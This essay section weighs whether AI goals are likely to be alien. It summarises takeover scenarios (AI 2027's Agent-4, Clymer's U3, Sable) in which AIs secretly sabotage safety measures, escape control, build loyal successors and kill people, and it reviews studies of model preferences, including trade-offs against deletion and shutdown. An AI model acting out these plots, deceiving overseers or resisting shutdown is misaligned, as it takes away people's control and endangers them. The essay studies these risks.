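The fact that nobody can predict an AI's exact goals supports the conclusion that they are probably bad only if training spreads probability widely across possible goals and most of that probability falls on goals that are bad for people. Someone who compares AI to a lottery has to show that training meets both conditions, because an outcome can be predictable in general even when its details aren't. For example, nobody can predict the exact words of the next email or the exact characters a cat will type, but only the email is likely to make sense.

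Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the pessimists to creationists who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The creationists leave out natural selection, which keeps improvements and builds on them. The proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Gyges argues that developers also search near the systems they already have, using data full of human concerns. Gyges thinks a claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" makes sense only if someone imagines those preferences being drawn at random.

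The comparison to creationism is fair to arguments that infer doom directly from the size of the space of possible minds. It is less fair to Carlsmith, who counts only among AIs that training has already selected for high reward. Unlike a creationist, a pessimist can accept that selection produces what it selects for, and worry that training selects for behaviour that looks good to the developers.

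A discussion in 2026 reached a similar point. A critic of counting observed that of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet real animals have legs because legs were useful to their ancestors. He added that nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that produces AIs that don't kill people as reliably as evolution produced animals with legs. A defender of counting largely agreed that the outcome depends mostly on the details of training. He used counting as his starting point, giving a random network with superhuman abilities almost no chance of being friendly, but he suggested with made-up figures that pre-training on human text might raise this to about 20 per cent and post-training to perhaps 50.

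Rejecting a counting argument doesn't make its conclusion false. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, and their objections to the principle of indifference can't justify such a low figure. They briefly give some positive reasons, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith considers this kind of evidence much more interesting than the dispute about indifference. Another commenter agreed that both counting arguments were weak but thought it too early for so much confidence. He wrote that training might simply reward deception more than honesty, a concern that doesn't depend on a counting argument.

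Anyone who gives a probability should give a reason for it, whether it is 0.1 per cent or 99 per cent. The decision to build a system is a different matter. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold before they let traffic onto it, even if nobody has shown that it will fall. The same standard would require AI developers to provide evidence about the goals of a system that could overpower people, even if every argument that those goals are probably alien had failed. How much evidence they need depends on how likely a disaster is and whether they could repair the damage.

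## Takeover stories with alien goals, 2025 and 2026

People can argue that an AI's goals will probably be bad without saying what those goals are, but a detailed story about an AI takeover needs either a specific goal or a plot that works without one. Three stories from 2025 take different approaches.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI called U3 that becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its creators' computers. It sabotages their safety measures and spreads to rival countries and independent networks. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, and releases engineered diseases. Some of these use mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. U3 has prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human helpers, so it outgrows what remains of the world's governments. It confines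 the few survivors to places it manages.

Each of these steps would help an AI that wanted staples, scientific knowledge or high test scores, so nobody could work out U3's final goal from the plot alone, or tell whether that goal could be traced to training. The survivors are a slightly better clue. An AI that keeps some people alive after winning may care about them a little, as Christiano thought likely, but it may also find them useful or barely worth the effort of killing.

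### How Agent-4 gets its goals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of its AI's motives. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it trains a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5 and races a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings OpenBrain slows down, and in the other it keeps racing.

Pre-training gives OpenBrain's models a good understanding of human concepts and the ability to write like almost any author. The company then trains them to be helpful, harmless and honest, according to a document called the Spec. At first this works, and the models settle into the character of an honest assistant.

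Training on long, difficult tasks then distorts that character. The model may stop counting a convenient statement as a lie if it isn't sure the statement is false. It may decide that helping with a task matters more than being honest about it. Some of its instrumental goals also become final ones. At first, the model gathers information because this makes it a better assistant. Reasoning through this every time uses computation and occasionally interferes with the work, so training gradually removes that step, until the model wants information for its own sake. Yudkowsky tells a similar story about natural selection and the human desire for novelty.

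Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and receives far more of this training. Its main drives are to write working code, find problems quickly and avoid wasting computing power, but it also acquires curiosity and a desire for power. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in its work, but the collective of several hundred thousand copies tries to preserve itself, for much the same reasons as human organizations do. Agent-4 cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulations as an annoyance.

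Agent-4's goals are alien only in the sense that they differ from what the developers intended. Even this difference is partial, since OpenBrain did want working code and successful research. An engineer could work out afterwards how training produced the goals, and Kokotajlo and colleagues foresaw their general kind well enough to write the story. Humans also want knowledge and power, so Agent-4 is inhuman mainly in wanting them without caring about anyone.

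### A successor with one goal

OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 is supposed to design Agent-5 to follow the Spec. It secretly plans to give Agent-5 different goals, but discovers that it doesn't know what its own goals are. It has a jumble of conflicting drives and can't tell which it would keep if it thought for longer, so it postpones the question. It builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for the Agent-4 collective, so that the collective can grow and flourish in whatever ways it turns out to want.

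Out of context, this goal sounds much stranger than curiosity or a liking for good code. But it has the clearest origin of any goal in the story, because its designer chose it on purpose. A human who discovered Agent-4's plan could predict what Agent-5 would want, using the first of Bostrom's ways of predicting an AI's behaviour.

Daniel Filan questioned this part of the plot when he interviewed Eli Lifland in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. He asked why Agent-4 succeeds almost at once if people find it so hard to give an AI the goals they choose. Lifland answered that Agent-4 is far more capable than human researchers and puts perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem. He added that it may be easier for an AI to pass on a goal it already has than for people to instil a new one.

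Filan suggested that this could happen if the results of training look random to humans but are much the same every time, because an AI could then reproduce its own goals by repeating the training that produced them. But he saw a difficulty with the goals in this story, since an AI that wants power wants it for itself. If Agent-4 repeated its own training, its successor might also want power and so be a rival. Agent-4 therefore has to learn how to set a goal deliberately, and in the scenario it does this by working out how its own network functions.

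In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually pursues a compromise between the misaligned goals of Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. Robot factories spread over much of the planet, and in 2030 Consensus-1 decides that the remaining people are in the way. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

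In *AI 2027*, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. Bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. A footnote describes those drives as a "complicated kludgy mess" aimed at impressive research, knowledge, resources and power for the collective. According to the footnote, Agent-4 followed principles such as honesty only as a means to other ends.

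The creatures are the most alien thing in the story, but their origin is easy to guess. OpenBrain's training rewarded work that looked good to the people and AIs who checked it, so Agent-4 may well have come to want approval. Once it has unlimited power and no concern for people, it can get approval most reliably from animals bred to give it. An engineer might have predicted the desire for approval, but hardly the offices full of these creatures. Many people want approval too, so this is a case of nearly human values under extreme optimization.

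### Choosing a goal for the story

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sorts the goals that an AI like Agent-3 might have into six groups. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, each estimated how likely a group was to feature prominently in the AI's behaviour.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
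| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or doing what training would reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, including knowledge and power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to at least 250 per cent because an AI can have several goals at once. It might balance them against each other, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. It might also pursue different goals in different situations. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, an AI thinks of itself as following the Spec but usually persuades itself that this means earning reward. It obeys the Spec against its own interests only where the wording is unmistakable.

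A proxy is something that correlated with reward in training. Suppose Agent-3 learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games, most of which show a score. It might come to want scores to go up. If someone later added a score counter to its office messaging program, the counter would distract it from its work. Nobody at OpenBrain would have intended this, but anyone who knew about the games could explain it.

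Truly alien goals belong in the last group. Kokotajlo gives the counting argument for this group, writing that "the vast majority of possible goals" belong there, but he immediately adds that for most particular goals in it, it is hard to tell a plausible story about how training would produce them. The group also includes many possibilities that aren't alien. An AI might copy the behaviour of fictional AIs from the science fiction it has read. It might adopt an ideology after reasoning about ethics, as some people do, or discover an objective morality and obey it. Larsen's 90 per cent is therefore not an estimate that the AI will want something like squiggles. Only one of the possibilities Kokotajlo lists in this group, that training settles on whichever goal is simplest, could easily produce such a goal.

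The three disagree widely about the other rows. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that the pursuit of reward will be prominent, while Larsen gives 5%. They wrote the same story and knew the same research, so their disagreement is a fair indication of how little anyone knew in 2025 about which goals a given training process would produce.

The team had to pick a goal for the story, and chose an AI for which knowledge, resources and power had become final goals. Lifland recalled on AXRP that they gave this particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The table's figures for proxies are higher because that group includes many other goals, such as the score counter. He also said that the team had no model of alignment comparable to its forecasts of how fast AI would improve. They made the AIs misaligned mainly because the typical member of the team already expected this. The scenario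 explains how an AI could acquire bad goals, but the fact that its AIs acquire them is not further evidence that real ones would.

### Mink, the nests and Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger conclusion, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they try to support it without naming a specific goal the AI would have. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained.

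They argue for this in stages. Training an AI to succeed at hard problems makes it behave as if it wants things, because persistence and planning lead to success. The drives that training rewards may not be the intended ones. As the AI becomes more capable, it gets options it didn't have in training, and it may also change itself. An accident at any stage could change its final preferences, so even someone who understood the first stage perfectly couldn't predict them.

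Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose company trains it to delight its users so that they keep paying. In the simplest case, Mink comes to want delighted users, and with enough power it might use drugs to keep people permanently delighted. With one added complication, Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners that express delight more readily than any human, much as people turned to sucralose instead of sugar. Further complications make what Mink prefers less and less like a happy customer.

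Each version of Mink results from its training. The simplest version is easy to predict, but the later ones are not, because nobody knows which complications a real AI would go through, or how many. The artificial partners serve the same purpose as the approving creatures in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's team and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how predictable an AI's goals are, but both groups imagine an AI that learned to please people and ends up pleasing crude imitations of them.

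The Mink parable supports the claim about prediction better than the claim that alignment is vanishingly unlikely. All the complications in the parable make the outcome worse for people. In a real system, some complications might not make it worse, and the parable gives no way to estimate how often that would happen. The stronger claim therefore still depends on the disputed counting arguments.

Another parable in the book describes aliens who care strongly about the number of stones in a nest. To them a nest with the wrong number is simply wrong, and they find it hard to imagine an intelligent species that doesn't care. The parable has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's fable of the Pebblesorters, from seventeen years earlier, and like that fable it omits the case of minds that learn from their makers.

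The book's extinction story is about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic trains it and runs it on an enormous number of chips to solve very hard mathematical problems. Sable thinks in a form that people can't read, and while working on the problems it concludes that it would get more of what it wants if Galvanic didn't control it. Copies of Sable escape, obtain money and recruit people. Later they release a virus that causes cancer, and a desperate world gives its AIs more computing power to search for treatments. When Sable no longer needs people, it transforms the Earth for its own purposes and nobody survives.

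Sable's final goals remain vague. Training has given it odd preferences that Galvanic didn't want, and the plot requires little more detail. This vagueness is consistent with the book's view that nobody could foresee such preferences, but it also prevents readers from examining how training produced them. Agent-4's history is detailed enough for a critic to identify any of a dozen points where it might be wrong.

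### The same plots with other goals

In all three stories, the takeover would work equally well if the AI had ordinary ambitions. If Sable wanted power and knowledge, as Agent-4 does, it would still escape, raise money and release the virus, because these are means to an end. U3 would still start its war for the same reason. If Agent-4 cared about the number of stones in nests, it would still hide its intentions from OpenBrain and build a loyal successor. The factories and drones of 2030 would be the same, but nests would replace the laboratories and there would be no creatures in offices.

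The stories require an AI that pursues some long-term result, would achieve more of it with more resources, and gives little weight to the people who stand in its way. Many alien goals would lead an AI to behave like this, and so would the ambitions of a sufficiently ruthless human. An AI that cared only about passing the tests in front of it would have no reason to plan for 2030. An AI that rejected every option to seize power, as Carlsmith hopes AIs can learn to do, might want very odd things and still do as it was told.

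In the other ending of *AI 2027*, some of the people in charge of OpenBrain dream of taking over the world. The company's executives could secretly train its AIs to be loyal to them, while the AIs appeared to serve everybody. The takeover would go much as it does in the race ending, but few dictators want to live on a planet with no people. An AI's alien goals therefore mostly affect what happens after the takeover.

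Even then, the AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Consensus-1 kills people in 2030 because they obstruct its factories, but it could have moved them instead. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, and said that many of the scenario's other writers were close to 50 per cent when they published it. Like Christiano, he thinks that an AI could spare people while giving up very little, perhaps by moving them to Antarctica, and might do so if it cared about them even slightly. It might also spare them in the hope of getting something in return from distant aliens who cared about humans, through a kind of bargain in which the two sides can't communicate but each predicts what the other will do.

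The book's argument depends on strange goals much more than the scenario does. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim only to depict one of many possible futures, so they can accept that their AI might have had other goals and spared everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die whichever company builds superintelligence first, so they must hold that nearly every goal training could produce would lead to that result.

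The slowdown ending also shows that an AI's unpredicted goals do much less damage if people can read its thoughts and identify those goals before it has power. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a less capable system that reasons in English. Safer-1 is trained in largely the same way and also acquires the wrong goals. But because researchers can see what it is thinking, it cannot plot against them for long, and they learn exactly how its goals went wrong.

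### After AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, has since produced another scenario, *AI 2040*. Steven Veld, a trainee researcher who worked with the group, wrote one in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. One of his AIs lets China steal it and makes the theft look genuine, because it needs someone with enough chips to run it. This would make sense for an AI with almost any long-term goal.

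Lifland now thinks that competition between companies will be closer than *AI 2027* assumed, and that this could lead to AIs with more varied goals, some aligned and others not. He is unsure whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate against humans, because this depends on how similar their goals are. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain in 2028. The more AIs' goals differ, the harder it may be for them to agree on what to build together, although they could still divide up the resources.

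On AXRP, Lifland also described how he would try to forecast an AI's goals. Unlike the lottery comparison, his method would start from a specific training process that might produce human-level AI. He would ask which goals that process could feasibly produce, without considering every possible goal. He would then estimate how far developers could narrow the range, for example by changing the training data or by catching the AI when it misbehaved and training it further. A computer model could repeat this for each new generation of AI. He doubts that such a model would be very useful yet, because nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that an AI is misaligned at any given step.

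### What a vivid story can contribute

Lifland's team wrote *AI 2027* partly because people who warned of an AI takeover rarely described one from beginning to end. A concrete story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, and it lets critics point to the step they don't believe.

Writing AI 2027 as a story made its team face two problems they might have missed in an abstract argument about power-seeking. First, they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took a long time, but couldn't make the politics seem realistic. In the ending they published, a few months are enough, which they regard as lucky. Second, they had to explain why Agent-4 doesn't run away. An escaped AI would have few chips and might get caught, whereas one that stays has OpenBrain's computers and soon advises the government.

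The details that make a story convincing also make it less probable. If a plot has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has a chance of about 33 per cent. Lifland accepts this, and says that the team aimed for a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He also warns against choosing the most likely event at every point. If a wild event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in five years is about 84 per cent, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. A realistic story must contain some unlikely events, so the strangeness of one event is a weak objection to the whole story.

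The same is true of an AI's final goal. A reader who thinks Agent-4's goals are improbable agrees with the people who invented them, but a catastrophe could still be likely, because other goals might end just as badly. A story in which a strange goal destroys the world also doesn't make strange goals more likely. Estimating the danger would require adding up the probabilities of all the goals that lead to disaster, and one story provides at most one of those probabilities.

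However, a detailed story can suggest what to look for in existing systems. In *AI 2027*, a model first learns to be an honest assistant, and long training on difficult tasks then weakens its honesty wherever nobody can check it. Researchers could test a model for this before and after such training, but they have no comparable test for Sable's preferences, which the story leaves unnamed.

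## Measuring what language models prefer, 2025 and 2026

Preference elicitation lets researchers look for odd goals in existing systems without deciding in advance what those goals might be. They give a language model many choices between two options and infer its preferences from its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that language models already have value systems, which become more coherent as the models become more capable. Some of the values they reported were unpleasant. For example, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

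### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. Some were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others were about the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. For each question, the researchers showed the model two descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the two options and asked again. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers didn't ask about all of them. They used a program to pick pairs that looked close in value and had come up least often.

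A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method for turning inconsistent choices into numbers. It assumes that each option has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the language model picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

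*P* = Φ(*d*/*s*),

where *d* is the average utility of *x* minus that of *y*, *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a model chooses 20 times between each pair of three gifts: a kayak, a horse and a car. It chooses the horse over the kayak 14 times (70 per cent) and the car over the horse 17 times (85 per cent). If *s* is 1 for every pair, the horse's average utility must be 0.52 above the kayak's, and the car's must be 1.04 above the horse's. The car's average utility is therefore 1.56 above the kayak's, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the car over the kayak 94 per cent of the time, or about 19 times out of 20.

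If the model's real answers are close to that, the three utilities describe its choices well. If it usually prefers the kayak to the car, its preferences form a cycle, and no utilities can reproduce them, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. With only three options, adjusting the variances could fit many other sets of percentages. A more demanding test is to fit utilities to some of a model's choices and then predict the rest.

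Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes favour one letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference, since the question forces it to pick an option. Across many models, counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

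### Coherence and capability

A model that chose at random between each pair of options would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1 per cent. More capable models also gave more consistent answers when the order of the options changed, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better.

The researchers then tested for stricter kinds of coherence. An agent that maximizes expected utility should value a 50 per cent chance of $100 halfway between $100 and nothing. Larger models came closer to this rule, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as in questions about who would win an election. They also tended to value situations by their likely consequences. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the consequences unrealistic, for example by stating that hard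 work made a promotion less likely. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results make it hard to dismiss the answers as random. They are weaker evidence that the models want the things they choose, because a system can give coherent answers on someone else's behalf. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer policy questions as various American politicians, and it produced a different set of utilities for each. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. This is not evidence that the model held all these politicians' values. The preferences it expresses without such an instruction may similarly belong to the assistant character it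 has learned to play, and whether it has other motives remains open.

### Ten lives for one

To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how much the number matters and *b* is the utility of a single life. They then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and valued about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist's. A similar comparison of years of healthy life put GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans.

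The ratio of ten to one may come from a weak preference. Suppose *s* is again 1 and *a* is 1 for both countries. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life if *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time. If *a* is 0.2 for both countries, a difference of 0.46 in *b* gives the same ratio, but the model would choose the Japanese life 68 per cent of the time. It takes ten American lives to make up for this slight preference because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Such indifference to numbers would also be a moral failing, but a different one from contempt for Americans.

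With logarithmic utility, going from 10 lives to 100 adds the same utility as going from 1 to 10. Similarly, people's concern often grows more slowly than the number of victims.

An exchange rate also may not predict what a model would advise or do. A model helping a charity distribute medicine has information about who is ill, the charity's goals and the law, and any leaning towards one nationality may make no difference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. They take the denial as a sign that direct questions don't reveal its real values. But the denial is also part of the model's behaviour, and predicting its advice requires knowing whether that advice will resemble the denial or the answers used to calculate the exchange rate.

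Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should make her state of health public, to models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They inferred the models' values first from short decisions, and then from the order of the arguments in longer answers, where they had asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, though post-training improved the agreement somewhat. The models were small, and some of the mismatch may come from their failing to order the arguments as asked. The result still casts doubt on inferring a model's advice from one-letter answers.

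### Letting the model decline

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities because the questions forced it to. They repeated the comparison with 11 countries and had the model rate how strongly it preferred saving lives in one country or the other. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a fifth point for "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison, so all the countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the unequal treatment but not the ten-to-one ratio.

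Their conclusion that the original result reflects the question more than the model goes a little too far. When forced to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, which shows that it can express indifference without a neutral option. If it had done this for lives, the original method would have given every country the same value. The ranking therefore reflects some regularity in the model's choices. But the regularity disappears when the model can answer that the lives are equal, which one wouldn't expect if the model were pursuing a goal. Unless it was hiding its preference, an agent that wanted to save Japanese people at the expense of Americans wouldn't give up the chance by choosing the neutral answer.

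The two teams also disagree about how much the presentation of a question affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts of computer code, but GPT-4o's utilities changed little. Khan and colleagues tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

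In another of their experiments, models compared cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first greatly changed its ratings when the letters differed in having a long-term or short-term outlook, but had almost no effect when they differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

Some of the disagreement comes from method, since Mazeika's team averages over both orders of the options to remove order effects. Averaging gives a stable number, but a user who asks a question once gets one answer in one format.

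### Points against deletion

Another way to test a preference is to make the model give something up for it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The models were told to maximize their points. In five versions of the game, they were also told that choosing 3 would lead to deletion, shutdown, less computing power, restricted abilities or more human oversight. The severity of the penalty ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at every level.

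A model with a coherent aversion to deletion should take the three points when the threat is low and give them up once the threat is severe enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching between levels 4 and 5. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any level above zero, but it ignored threats of shutdown. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model and threat or reward, and classified 5 as meaningfully coherent. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

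The low figure depends partly on strict definitions. GPT-4o's choices shifted by up to 90 percentage points as restrictions on its abilities became more severe, but the researchers counted this as weak because the change was irregular. A model that always chose 3 counted as showing no trade-off, although it may have been consistently following the instruction to maximize points. The models also had little reason to believe that a number in a prompt would lead to their deletion.

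The experiment counts against the idea that these models share a strong, general drive to survive. Such a drive should have made them react similarly to shutdown and deletion, but most did not react strongly to both. The results also didn't fit the idea that the models were simply planning for later rounds when the researchers told them it was the final round, with no future points to protect.

### Making an option better

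Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. They used the principle that someone who prefers a mild recession to a serious flood should also prefer an even milder recession to that flood. They took descriptions from Mazeika's collection and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After several checks they kept 100 ladders. They then asked the model to choose between each step and each of 30 other statements, repeating every question 20 times. A ladder passed against a statement if the model never chose a better step less often than a worse one.

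The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of these tests on average. They preferred the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time. The reversals appeared when the models compared those steps with something outside the ladder. A model might prefer a mild recession to a flood, and a milder recession to a mild one, yet prefer the flood to the milder recession.

Six models took the test with and without reasoning, meaning that they either wrote out their thoughts first or answered immediately.

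| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, most of all the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored above 60 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

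The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Their test is very strict, because a single small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. Seven different scores in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 cases, so even a 25 per cent pass rate is far above chance. A smooth rising curve also fitted the scores well on average. But a model can pass even if its scores never change, since a flat line never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the test and also had unusually flat curves, which may account for part of its success.

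The results are compatible with Mazeika's finding that cycles are rare in large models. Mazeika's team compared models over a wide range of ability and used a fixed list of options, while Ajayi's team looked mostly at recent models and varied the options. Coherence may rise quickly as models become competent and then depend more on how developers train them. But the ladders cast doubt on the inference that a utility function that fits these choices will also predict the model's choices in new situations. The argument about extreme optimization depends on such predictions, because a superintelligence would choose among options unlike any in the tests.

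### A wrong goal or a mess

Incoherent preferences suggest that an AI may fail in a different way from the squiggle maximizer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, asked whether models make the same mistakes every time or different ones. They divided error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if nearly all its error comes from inconsistency.

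Suppose two programming models each write code that has to pass two tests. The first always passes test one and fails test two, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in a random half of its attempts. Its average score is the same, but its bias² and variance are both 0.25 on each test, so its incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, using science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. Even among attempts at the same question, errors were more incoherent in the longer attempts, though these were about as accurate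 as the shorter ones. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Ajayi's finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent is compatible with these results, because Ajayi's team compared models with reasoning switched on and off, whereas Hägele's main result concerns attempts that happened to run longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in Hägele's experiments too.

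Hägele and colleagues expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, the scenarios with alien values describe the less likely kind of failure. The measurements support this only indirectly, because bias isn't the same as a wrong goal. For a single test, incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. A model that can't write a program fails its tests every time, so its incoherence is 0 and all its error counts as bias, although it has no unusual goal. If it improves until it passes half the time, its incoherence rises to 0.5.

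Variance in results also doesn't rule out a steady goal. A burglar who tries a different window each night fails in different ways while wanting the same thing. The tasks were short and had known right answers, so a model had little chance to pursue a long-term aim by varied means. The models date from 2025, and developers have since trained much more capable agents on longer tasks. Such training rewards recovering from mistakes and finishing the job, and could make the agents' behaviour more consistent.

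### Strange values or familiar biases

Most of the preferences in these studies look like distorted versions of human ones. People have long ranked lives by nationality or religion, though few would produce GPT-4o's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models they tested had similar, left-leaning views on American policy. GPT-4o also valued delayed money much as people do, with the value falling quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Preferring one's own well-being to a stranger's is also common among people.

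More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in the models' pre-training data. If training drew each model's goals from a vast range, as in the lottery comparison, models from different companies should not agree so much. Their agreement is therefore evidence against the lottery, though it bears more on the models' stated preferences than on their motives.

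Ajayi's results may also show the influence of human text. Models were less coherent about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, than about protecting life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the contradictions in their training text. However, the final set included only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so this explanation needs more data.

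Some evidence points the other way. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion surveys as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. After the researchers optimized the instructions, the models' answers were still nearly twice as far. National figures smooth out individual differences, so a single person's answers might also be some distance from them. Even so, a model can talk fluently about human values and still give a pattern of answers that matches no country's.

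These studies found nearly human values with distortions, and none found a preference as strange as a desire for squiggles. The distortions would still matter if premise 3 is true. An AI that valued its own well-being above people's, and had the power to act on it, might fill the world with comfortable copies of itself. That future could be as bad for humans as one full of squiggles, although someone could have predicted it from the AI's answers to an ordinary questionnaire.

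### Would a hidden goal appear?

A questionnaire can reveal only preferences between the things it mentions. The 500 descriptions cover money, politics, pets, careers, disasters and the treatment of AIs, because the people who wrote them chose subjects that people care about. If no option mentions exclamation marks, the imaginary AI tutor that wants them can answer every question as a thoughtful person would. Finding no alien preferences with such a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

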